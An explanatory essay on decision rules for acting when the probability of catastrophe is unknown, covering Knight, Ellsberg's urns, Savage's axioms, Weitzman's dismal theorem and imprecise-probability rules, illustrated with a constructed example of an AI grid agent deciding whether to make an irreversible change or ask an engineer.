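# How an AI agent should act when the probability of catastrophe is itself unknown

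## Known odds, unknown odds and the example used throughout

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure where its choices will lead. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, or an AI system that runs software on someone's behalf. Many real agents, unlike the textbook agent, cannot put a probability on every outcome that matters. An agent may hold several accounts of how the world works that disagree about how likely an action is to end in catastrophe, and have no evidence that settles which account is right.

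Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for acting when the odds are unknown. Under one rule, the agent averages the probabilities from rival accounts into a single number. Under another, it keeps every probability it cannot rule out, which leaves some choices unsettled. Under more cautious rules, it plans for the worst account it finds plausible, or refuses any action whose chance of harm under that account exceeds a fixed limit. Agents with the same evidence can therefore act differently if they follow different rules. Comparing the rules requires some vocabulary and a shared example.

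### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Here x ranges over the possible outcomes of action a. A gamble that yields 20 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 14 − 3 = 11. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble over a sure 9 but turns it down for a sure 12.

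The usual defence of the rule rests on consistency axioms and applies even to a gamble taken only once. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles with known odds obey a few such axioms must choose as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for known odds. An agent that obeys his axioms chooses as if it held one definite probability for every event, including events for which no frequencies exist. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) gives the example of life elsewhere in the universe. If every rational agent must obey Savage's axioms, unknown odds pose no special problem, because the agent can calculate expected utility from its own degrees of belief.

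### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight had argued decades earlier that uncertainty comes in two kinds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for the kind that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference depends on whether one can group the case with others like it. A die needs no records, since its symmetry fixes the odds. A fire insurer cannot deduce how many buildings will burn but can count how many did. In an example that Knight borrowed, champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and book the loss as a cost of business. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such odds to use, because the decision is too unlike any other for a tally of past cases to help. The manufacturer has to rely on an estimate and some sense of how far to trust it. Knight treated those as two separate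 judgments and thought that people act on both.

Knight nevertheless thought that people facing uncertainty use probabilities. For a single decision, Knight wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between the measurable and the unmeasurable kind, because the person turns an opinion into a fraction and acts on it like any other probability. In Knight's example, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the two colours were equally likely. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, therefore interpret Knight's distinction as being about whether objective probabilities exist. They credit John Maynard Keynes, writing in the same year as Knight, with the first formal account of beliefs that no number can represent.

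"Knightian uncertainty" has since shifted in meaning and now generally refers to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which decision theorists call ambiguity. They reserve "risk" for uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities the agent knows.

### Ellsberg's urns

Knight claimed that the difference between known and unknown odds does not matter for a single choice. That claim had no sharp test for forty years, until *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described choices in which many reasonable people treat the two differently and so violate Savage's axioms.

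The simplest of these choices involves two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour, while the proportion in Urn I is undisclosed. The player picks an urn, draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour. Most people prefer to draw from Urn II, whether the right colour is red or black.

Suppose such a player assigns probability r to drawing a red ball from Urn I. The urn holds only red and black balls, so the probability of black is 1 − r. Preferring Urn II for the red bet implies that r is less than 0.5. Preferring Urn II for the black bet implies that 1 − r is less than 0.5, so r is greater than 0.5, which contradicts the first result. Unusual feelings about money can't explain the preferences either. The only prizes are $100 and nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less and maximises expected utility takes the likelier win.

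Ellsberg's other urn challenges Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a change common to both options leave their ranking the same. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. But if yellow also pays $100 on both bets, most people prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, which violates the principle. Machina and Siniscalchi give the widely accepted explanation that people pick the bet whose odds they know. Red wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while black's chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Once yellow also pays, black-or-yellow has a chance of exactly 2/3, while red-or-yellow's chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

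Ellsberg wanted considered answers, so he gave people time to see that their choices conflicted with the axioms and to revise them. Some did, but others, including Savage, kept their answers. A minority preferred the unknown mix, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. The majority pattern is common in later experiments but far from universal. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of subjects avoided the ambiguous option. Researchers have recently tested language models on the urns too.

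The preference for Urn II looks odd because a bettor can get the same odds from Urn I. If the bettor tosses a fair coin to choose the winning colour before drawing, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Howard Raiffa made a related argument at the time, and Ellsberg replied that mixing the bets in this way changes the choice.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested a version of the coin toss in an experiment. Their known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, so a bet on white won 49 per cent of the time. Their unknown urn held green and yellow balls. Subjects planned in advance how they would bet after seeing two balls drawn from the unknown urn, each put back after its draw. If one ball is green and the other yellow, the two orders are equally likely, so a plan to bet on whichever colour came first wins half the time, whatever the urn's mix. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects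 planned to bet on white whichever order the two colours came in, which gave them only a 49 per cent chance. None of the classical theories of ambiguity aversion allows that choice. The sample is small, but if people answer Ellsberg's original urn questions on the same impulse, their answers are weak evidence that they follow any of the theories devised to explain them. Ellsberg was interested in a separate question, whether an agent *ought* to treat unknown odds differently.

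### Four things that are easy to confuse

A probability can be low without being ambiguous. If an urn holds 10,000 balls and exactly one is black, the chance of drawing black is 0.0001, and nobody has any reason to doubt that figure.

A poorly supported probability may be high, low or middling. So8res, on the forum LessWrong, retells an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about a spectator at three tennis matches. In the first match, the spectator knows that the players are evenly matched. In the second, the spectator knows nothing about either player. In the third, the spectator knows that one player is far better but not which one. The spectator might give the first-named player a 0.5 probability of winning in all three. In the first match, that estimate rests on knowledge of the players, and one more piece of news would barely shift it. In the third, a single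 hint could move it close to 0 or 1.

Risk aversion is an attitude to gambles whose odds the agent knows. A risk-averse agent prefers a surer, smaller gain to a gamble that pays more on average. So8res notes that most people would take a certain $1 billion over an even chance of $10 billion. Expected utility theory can account for this preference because each extra dollar can add less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, a sure $100 has a utility of 10, while an even chance of $300 has an expected utility of about 8.7, although the gamble pays $150 on average.

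Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the prizes are the same. Ellsberg's bets isolate this preference because the prizes never vary, so the curve of a person's utility for money cannot explain their choices. Ellsberg described people who do not actually expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. Changing the curve of the utility function cannot reproduce that behaviour.

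What looks like ambiguity aversion may be suspicion of whoever offers the bet. A bookmaker who offers even money on one player in a lopsided match may know who is better, and So8res points out that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would also refuse the bet, because it would treat the offer as evidence against that player. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, tested something close to this with an Ellsberg experiment that kept the ambiguity but removed the experimenter's informational advantage. Subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. That is one experiment, but it gives some reason to think that part of the usual preference for known odds is a sensible wariness of better-informed opponents. An agent deciding whether to alter a machine usually faces no opponent who chose the odds, so it would not have this reason to hold back.

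### Sets of plausible models

A set of probabilities can distinguish the spectator at the first tennis match from the spectator at the third, which a single probability cannot do. Urn I might contain anything from 0 to 100 red balls, which gives 101 possible probabilities of red, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each possible content of the urn is a small world model, meaning a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action. The probability distributions that an agent does not rule out form its set of plausible models, which has only one member under risk. Philosophers call this set a credal set, and optimisation researchers call it an ambiguity set.

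Such sets also occur outside the laboratory. Heal and Millner plot twenty probability distributions, all published by respectable research groups, for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The distributions differ considerably, mostly because the groups used different climate models.

An agent may also attach weights to the models in its set. When evidence arrives, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the evidence under that model and then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. The updated weights are the agent's posterior. The agent then has both a set and a posterior over it, and much of the disagreement between the decision rules is about how much the agent should rely on those weights.

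### Why catastrophes are the hard case

Ordinary ambiguity tends to shrink with experience. A player who could draw from Urn I a few hundred times, putting the ball back each time, would soon know its contents well enough to bet. An agent has little chance to learn the odds of a catastrophe this way.

The records are too short to distinguish reliably between very different odds of disaster. Suppose operators have made 100 comparable changes to similar systems and nothing has gone wrong. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per change, a clean run would occur about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If it were 1 in 10,000, a clean run would occur about 99 per cent of the time. The clean run therefore favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of less than three, although the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

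A long record can also fail to cover the conditions being forecast. Heal and Millner contrast election polls, which an analyst can weight by each pollster's past accuracy, with models of the economic damage from climate change. The world has warmed too little since industrialisation for the effect to stand out in economic growth figures, so how well a model fits past data is little guide to how accurate its forecast is for much greater warming.

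An agent that lacks data can often run a trial and adjust to the result. But for some catastrophes, the only complete trial is the catastrophe itself. A simulation helps, but its builders had to make assumptions about the parts of the system that nobody understands well.

The agent may also get no second attempt. Knight observed that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a decision as wholly isolated, since similar ones will recur, except when it stakes a whole fortune or a life. Expected utility does not strictly need repetition, because a sufficiently negative utility already accounts for the permanence of the loss. But an agent that misjudges the probability of catastrophe may never get the chance to notice the error and do better next time, as it could with an ordinary probability.

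### The power-grid example

The following case is a constructed one. Its numbers describe no real grid.

An AI agent that helps run a regional power grid has found a change to the control software that would improve the grid's performance but can't be reversed. Acting is worth 10 if all goes well and −10,000 if it causes a catastrophe. The agent can instead ask an engineer first. This is a form of deferral, which means handing a decision to a human or another trusted decider, or asking before acting. Asking is worth a sure 6, after subtracting the loss from delay and assuming that the engineer's involvement removes the danger. Declining to make the change is worth 0. These figures are utilities, so they already include any risk aversion.

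The agent has three world models, which differ only in the probability of catastrophe if it acts. Its posterior probability is much higher for the optimistic model than for the other two.

| World model | Chance of catastrophe | Posterior weight | Value of acting | Value of asking first | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 8.999 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.001 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 6 | 0 |
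| Pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.01 | −90.1 | 6 | 0 |

Each value of acting is the expected utility under a single model. For the optimistic model, it is 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = 8.999. If the probability of catastrophe is p, acting is worth 10 − 10,010p. Acting therefore beats asking only when p is below about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, and beats declining only when p is below 1 in 1,001. The middle model's probability is just above the second threshold, so acting and declining are almost tied under it. Asking beats declining in every row, and acting beats asking only in the first, which has nine-tenths of the weight.

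## The case for averaging the models into one probability

An agent that averages its models treats uncertainty about a probability like any other uncertainty. It weights each model by its credibility, averages their probabilities of catastrophe and maximises expected utility with the result. This is the Bayesian position, in which Bayes' rule supplies the weights. So8res, who defends it, admits that people often cannot produce a precise probability and may misuse the evidence they have, but they still have to act. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and nothing favours either end, So8res would bet as though it were 0.5.

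Suppose someone offers a bet on heads that on average gains 5 cents if the chance of heads is 0.5 but loses 6 cents if it is 0.4, along with a matching bet on tails. An averaging agent takes either bet. An agent that looks only at the worst case refuses each bet on its own, though it would accept both together for a certain 10 cents. So8res objects that in life the second offer often never comes, but does not treat this as decisive, since the cautious agent does better in the worst case. Bayesians also argue that agents who follow other rules can lose money over a sequence of choices. Their deepest argument is Savage's theorem.

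### What Savage's axioms require

*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains Savage's system as a theory of bets. A state of the world is a description complete enough to determine what every bet pays. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and seven axioms constrain how an agent ranks acts.

The agent must be able to compare any two acts, and its preferences must not be circular. Its ranking of two acts must depend only on the states in which they differ. This is the sure-thing principle, which many of Ellsberg's subjects violated. The agent must rank prizes in the same order in every state, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. It must prefer at least one consequence to another. If it strictly prefers one act to another, then for any consequence, however bad, there must be an event so improbable that making either act lead to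 that consequence in that event would not change the preference. Finally, if the agent likes every possible consequence of one act at least as much as the whole of another act, it must like the first act at least as much as the second.

Savage proved that an agent satisfies all seven axioms exactly when it ranks acts by expected utility, using a single probability measure and a bounded utility function. The axioms don't distinguish between a random event and a fixed fact that the agent doesn't know. Pawitan and Lee point out that the theory applies just as well to a horse race that has already finished, if the bettor hasn't heard the result. The agent likewise doesn't know which model of the power grid is correct, so it assigns each model a probability.

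Savage's story of a businessman shows why the sure-thing principle is appealing. The businessman would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee note that the story involves two acts while the axiom relates four, so it instead illustrates the simpler idea of dominance, that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state. Baccelli and Hartmann have since proved that the axiom is equivalent to a dominance condition, which brings the story closer to the axiom.

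Savage used the axioms to correct his own instincts. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him two choices between gambles with known odds, he answered as most people do, found that his answers broke the sure-thing principle, and changed one of them. Pawitan and Lee observe that the principle showed only that his two answers conflicted, not which one he should change. According to the archival study *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage defended the axioms as a standard of rational choice but told his critics that he would carefully consider a more realistic system if they produced one.

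### Why only the mean matters for a single choice

In the power-grid example, where acting is worth 10 − 10,010p, an agent with weight wᵢ on a model that gives probability pᵢ calculates:

EU(act) = Σ wᵢ(10 − 10,010pᵢ) = 10 − 10,010 Σ wᵢpᵢ

The individual probabilities affect the decision only through their weighted mean, so any other set of models with the same mean would give the same answer. Here the mean is 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.0001 = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600. Making the change has an expected value of 7.2, compared with 6 for asking the engineer, so the agent makes the change.

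This reduction works because expected utility is linear in p, but it fails once the same unknown p applies to many choices. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 such changes and one model is correct for all of them. A known probability of 0.00028 per change would give about a 24 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The agent's three models give about 15 per cent. The average number of catastrophes is the same in both cases, but under the three models they are more concentrated in the unlikely case that the pessimistic model is true.

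### How averaging can make an agent cautious

Averaging can lead to a different decision than relying on the likeliest model, the optimistic one. The mean is nearly three times the optimistic model's probability, and the pessimistic model accounts for 36 per cent of it with only 1 per cent of the weight. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 15,000 instead of 10,000, the averaging agent would value acting at 5.8 and ask first, while an agent that used only the optimistic model would value acting at 8.5 and still go ahead.

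Averaging also lets the agent calculate how much value it should give up to ask the engineer. Removing the danger raises the value of the change from 7.2 to 10, so the agent should accept a loss of up to 2.8 to involve the engineer. The delay loses 4, so the agent should not ask, but it would if the engineer could answer quickly enough to bring the loss below 2.8.

Information can also be valuable when it does not reduce the danger. Suppose an audit would reveal which of the three models is true. If the optimistic model is true, the agent acts and gets 8.999. Otherwise it asks and gets 6. The expected result is 0.9 × 8.999 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the audit is worth up to 1.5. A less conclusive test would be to run the change 100 times on a test system that fails as often as the real grid but harms nobody. If all 100 runs succeed, which has a probability of about 98 per cent, the value of acting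 rises to 7.9. If any run fails, the agent asks. The test is worth about 0.6 because the agent can choose after seeing the result.

Learning before changing the grid has this value because the change is irreversible. Heal and Millner credit the analysis of such cases in environmental economics to 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. An averaging agent may therefore delay an action that looks good on current evidence, even if it has no special aversion to ambiguity.

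### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which averaging produces almost unlimited caution. He asked how much consumption a society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in a future that climate change may have impoverished.

The answer depends on marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. In the utility function economists commonly use, marginal utility at consumption C is C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth its present level, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable. If Y is the natural logarithm of C, marginal utility is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.

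Suppose first that Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Terrible futures then become rarer faster than they become worse, and expected marginal utility is finite:

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

Now suppose the society does not know the scale parameter s, which determines how widely outcomes spread. It has to estimate s from a finite number of observations, and its prior gives large values little weight but does not exclude them. To find the probability of each future, it averages the bell curves for all possible values of s, weighted by its posterior for s.

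The average has a fatter tail than a bell curve, because far from the centre nearly all the probability comes from the few very wide curves in the mixture. In Weitzman's main example it is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre. Marginal utility grows exponentially over the same range, which is eventually faster than any power of that distance, so its expected value is infinite. Extra data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the expected value finite.

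*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10 per cent chance of 4.5°C or more. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045 per cent under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 per cent under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck assumes that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T and sets η at 2. Expected marginal utility is then infinite under the fat-tailed distribution, but only 13 times its no-warming level under the thin-tailed one.

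Weitzman inferred that decision theory may not need a separate postulate of ambiguity aversion, at least for open-ended catastrophes, because an ordinary maximiser of expected utility is already much more averse to an unknown scale parameter than to a known one. The vaguer the evidence about the tail, the more the tail matters. People commonly do the opposite and set speculative risks aside until someone can measure them.

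### Replies to the theorem

Taken literally, an infinite expected benefit means that society should spend nearly all its income on preventing climate change. Pindyck finds that conclusion not credible and attributes it to a utility function in which marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Near-zero consumption usually means death, so marginal utility should be very large there, but not necessarily infinite. If marginal utility is capped, the expected benefit is finite even when the tail is fat. Depending on the cap, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

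In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), William Nordhaus argued that the theorem needs more than a fat tail. If the probabilities of falls in consumption follow a power law with exponent k, expected marginal utility diverges only if η is at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found it was about 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 per cent. Even the lower estimate would require η to be at least about 3.4, whereas Weitzman treats 2 as plausible. However, these countries collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a global catastrophe.

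Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, their infinite expected loss is the same under every policy, so it gives a government no reason to choose one over another. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts part of this objection. If a society could transfer consumption to the future with certainty, it would still be best not to transfer everything, even if the first unit transferred were infinitely valuable. But real climate policies can't guarantee such a transfer. Millner combined a standard damage function with a published fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity and found that expected welfare could diverge under every policy once η exceeded 1.5. He concluded that only the objection to the utility function remains valid.

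Savage's theorem supports that objection, since an agent that obeys all seven axioms has a bounded utility function and can never face an infinite expected loss. Weitzman had anticipated the remedy of capping the loss and thought that it moved the problem elsewhere. His own model sets a floor on consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its destruction. If η is 2 and society values its survival at 100 times annual consumption per head, the floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 per cent. An extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth roughly 10,000 times as much as today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. A cap makes the expected loss finite, but the size of that loss depends heavily on the value society places on its survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

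### A verdict that depends on the weights

The grid agent's decision involves no infinities, but it is similarly sensitive to the weights. If the other two models keep their relative weights, asking becomes better than acting once the weight on the pessimistic model rises from 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Few people could justify giving an untested model of a power grid one of those weights rather than the other. An agent would need roughly 80 uneventful changes to move from 2.2 per cent to 1 per cent, so two agents with the same short record can reach opposite decisions because their priors differ.

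Bayesians have a method for finding an agent's weights. In Pawitan and Lee's version, the agent names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs, and another person then decides whether the agent must buy or sell at that price. An agent whose probability is 0.25 should name $25, because at any other price the other person could force it into a bad deal. The method measures the agent's opinion but does not show that an agent with a different opinion has made a mistake.

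Published models are also rarely independent, which is a problem for averaging them. Heal and Millner point out that climate models share data, physical principles and sets of equations, so several models that agree may provide little more evidence than one. They object that combining such models into a single distribution mixes "largely arbitrary subjective judgements" with better-founded probabilities.

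Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about this step. Weitzman had averaged 22 published distributions for climate sensitivity and found a worrying upper tail. Nordhaus replied that if the studies contain even partly independent evidence, combining them should narrow the distribution, so averaging their extreme percentiles overstates the danger. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) defended the average, arguing that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models, not repeated measurements within one model. He added that the tail would still disturb him if Nordhaus's correction cut the probability of exceeding 6.4°C from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. In the grid example, changing the pessimistic model's weight by about that much is enough to reverse the decision.

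Critics also complain that averaging ignores how well supported a probability is. If engineers had tested a second grid so thoroughly that every credible model gave a 0.00028 chance of catastrophe, acting there would be worth 7.2. Acting is worth the same on the first grid, where 0.00028 is the average from three models that disagree by a factor of 100.

So8res answers a similar complaint by pointing out that a Bayesian does distinguish such cases in every decision except a single bet. The audit that identifies the true model is worth 1.5 on the first grid and nothing on the second, where there is no disagreement to resolve, so the averaging agent would investigate only the first. This is a good answer when the agent can investigate. When it must choose immediately and only once, averaging treats the two grids identically, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks that guesswork should itself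 count against an irreversible action.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

When an agent averages its models, the least credible one can also determine its decision. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh everything else. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function in Weitzman's theorem, this would be worth paying for even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of −1,000,000.

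The grid agent has the same problem. If we add a fourth model, with a weight of one in a trillion, under which making the change is certain to cause a loss of 10 trillion, the value of acting falls by 10, from 7.2 to −2.8, and the agent no longer acts. If we then add an equally far-fetched model under which any delay causes a loss of 20 trillion, the value of asking falls by 20, to −14, and the agent acts after all. These two models now determine the agent's choice, although neither has any evidence behind it and the optimistic model has nine-tenths of the weight.

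Bounding utility limits this effect, because if no loss can exceed a fixed size, a sufficiently small probability of it becomes unimportant. However, it also makes the agent insensitive to scale near the bound. Suppose that ruining one region has a utility of −10,000 and that no outcome can be worse than −20,000. The agent would then prefer a 1 per cent chance of ruining a continent of 100 regions (−200) to a 3 per cent chance of ruining a single region (−300), although the first gamble destroys over 30 times as many regions on average. Millner shows that even if each person's utility is bounded, a society that combines many people's preferences can still value a catastrophe as infinitely bad, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

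Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Nordhaus describes a building code that plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. He suggests repeating the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. The exact cut-off hardly matters if the recommended distance from the fault line levels off, but if the distance keeps growing, the cut-off determines the policy.

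A probability cut-off can easily discard risks that people rightly take seriously. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the United Nations' climate panel calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5 per cent. By that standard, most of the dangers people insure against are extremely unlikely, including car crashes and death in any given year. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide emissions came from the upper tail of climate sensitivity, even though he left out events with a probability of 1 per cent or less and assumed neither fat tails nor unlimited losses.

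Ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with dominance. Take two versions of the grid software that are identical except that one adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. An agent that treats such a chance as zero has no reason to prefer the safer version. The neglected risks also accumulate. With a cut-off of 1 in 2,000, the grid agent would disregard its 0.00028 probability of catastrophe and make every similar change, and after 1,000 of them the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. The agent could avoid this by applying the cut-off to the whole series of changes, but it would then need to decide how many future changes to include.

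## The case for keeping a set of probabilities and leaving some choices open

An agent that doesn't average its models can distinguish a well-tested grid from a poorly understood one with the same mean chance of catastrophe. It keeps every model it can't rule out, and when those models disagree about which option is better, it accepts that its beliefs don't determine which to choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this approach in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on it in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

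### Lower and upper probabilities

An agent's lower probability for an event is the smallest that any model in its set assigns, and its upper probability is the largest. For the grid agent, the lower probability of catastrophe is 0.0001 and the upper is 0.01. Each option likewise has a lower and an upper expectation. The expected utility of acting ranges from −90.1 to 8.999, while that of asking is 6 under every model.

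Walley interpreted these expectations as prices. A Bayesian agent names a single price for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, but Walley's agent can name one price for buying and another for selling. If its probabilities for the event run from 0.2 to 0.8, it will buy the ticket for up to $20 and sell it for $80 or more. At prices in between, it is not committed to trading.

The gap between the two prices should be wide when the evidence is thin. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. If an agent starts with a single probability of one half for A, a trustworthy friend's report that half of 500 throws landed on A leaves it unchanged. But if the agent starts with a set of priors that put the chance of A anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, each with the weight of 100 earlier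 throws, updating them all by Bayes' rule narrows the range to between 0.42 and 0.58.

A set can also be less arbitrary than a single number. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni describes someone who has considered many conflicting arguments about a question and sees no reason to prefer one way of weighing them. Any exact probability would express a judgment the person has not made. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

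### Which options the set rules out

An agent with a set of models cannot simply maximise expected utility, because the models may rank its options differently. Three well-known rules discard the options that compare badly and let the agent choose any of the rest.

Interval dominance discards an option only if its highest expected utility across the plausible models is below another option's lowest. Maximality discards an option if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every plausible model. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum post, tentatively traces maximality to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one plausible model.

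All three rules give the same result for the grid agent, and none uses the posterior weights. They rule out declining, because asking is worth 6 more under every model. They permit acting, which is best under the optimistic model, and asking, which is best under the other two.

Interval dominance is the weakest of the three rules. Suppose the agent could also install a wasteful version of the change that is worth 1 less than the original under every model. Maximality discards the wasteful version, but interval dominance keeps it, since its upper expectation of 7.999 is above the original's lower expectation of −90.1.

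Maximality and E-admissibility differ in a smaller case. One bet pays 10 if an event happens, another pays 10 if it doesn't, and a third option pays a sure 4. The probability p of the event lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the bets have expected values of 10p and 10(1 − p). The sure 4 beats the first bet when p is below 0.4 and the second when p is above 0.6. Maximality permits the sure 4 because neither bet is better than it for every p in this range. E-admissibility rules it out because, for any p, at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more, so the sure 4 is never the best option.

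| Rule | Discards an option when | Permits in the grid example | Permits in the betting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | its highest expectation is below another option's lowest | acting, asking | both bets, sure 4 |
| Maximality | one alternative is better under every model | acting, asking | both bets, sure 4 |
| E-admissibility | no model makes it best | acting, asking | both bets |

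Under maxmin, the agent picks the option with the highest lower expectation. It therefore takes the sure 4, because each bet could be worth as little as 2. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, it has an option worth 5 under every model. The sure 4 is then ruled out under maximality and no longer chosen under maxmin.

Taking the sure 4 is much like asking for help. Suppose an agent can pick one of two settings, only one of which will work, or ask an engineer, which takes up the engineer's time and so gives a middling result either way. E-admissibility would forbid the agent to ask, however little it knew about which setting was right. That seems a serious defect in a rule for cautious agents, at least when they cannot or should not choose by tossing a coin.

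In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) defends maximality against the opposite complaint, that it permits options which no plausible model recommends. Maximality depends only on comparisons between pairs of options. E-admissibility lacks this property, since in the betting example it permits the sure 4 against either bet alone but forbids it when both bets are available. Mogensen also sees it as an advantage that maximality allows the usual preferences in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which no single probability can justify together.

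### Preferences with gaps

An agent that uses maximality violates Savage's first requirement, that it be able to compare any two acts, because its preferences are incomplete. The grid agent, for example, has no preference between acting and asking, but it is not indifferent either.

Slightly improving one option shows whether an agent has a gap or is indifferent. Suppose the engineer starts answering faster, which raises the value of asking from 6 to 7. An indifferent agent would now ask. For the grid agent, acting is still better under the optimistic model, where its value is 8.999, and worse under the other two, so the choice remains open. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A rise from 34,000 to 40,000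 signatures on an open letter for a pause is slightly more evidence for pausing, but it need not resolve the question.

The same insensitivity makes some research worthless to the agent. An averaging agent would value running the change 100 times on a test system at about 0.6. An agent with three models in its set and no way to discard any of them would still find both acting and asking permissible after 100 clean runs. Only evidence strong enough to remove a model, such as the audit that identifies the true one, could change what maximality permits.

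### The rule can permit the dangerous act

Maximality permits the grid agent to make an irreversible change that is worth −90.1 under one of its own models. Even if that pessimistic model put the chance of catastrophe at one half, making the change worth about −5,000 under that model, maximality would still permit it because acting is preferable under the optimistic model. The rule forbids acting only when every plausible model puts the chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 2,500.

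Under maximality, an agent discards an option only if some alternative is better under every model in its set. Greater ignorance adds models to the set, and any of them can make that comparison fail, so it can only make maximality more lenient. People who use sets of probabilities because they want an agent to be careful when it knows little may think this is backwards.

Mogensen shows how far the leniency can go by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it did as much good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. Someone who wants to do the most good should apparently give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

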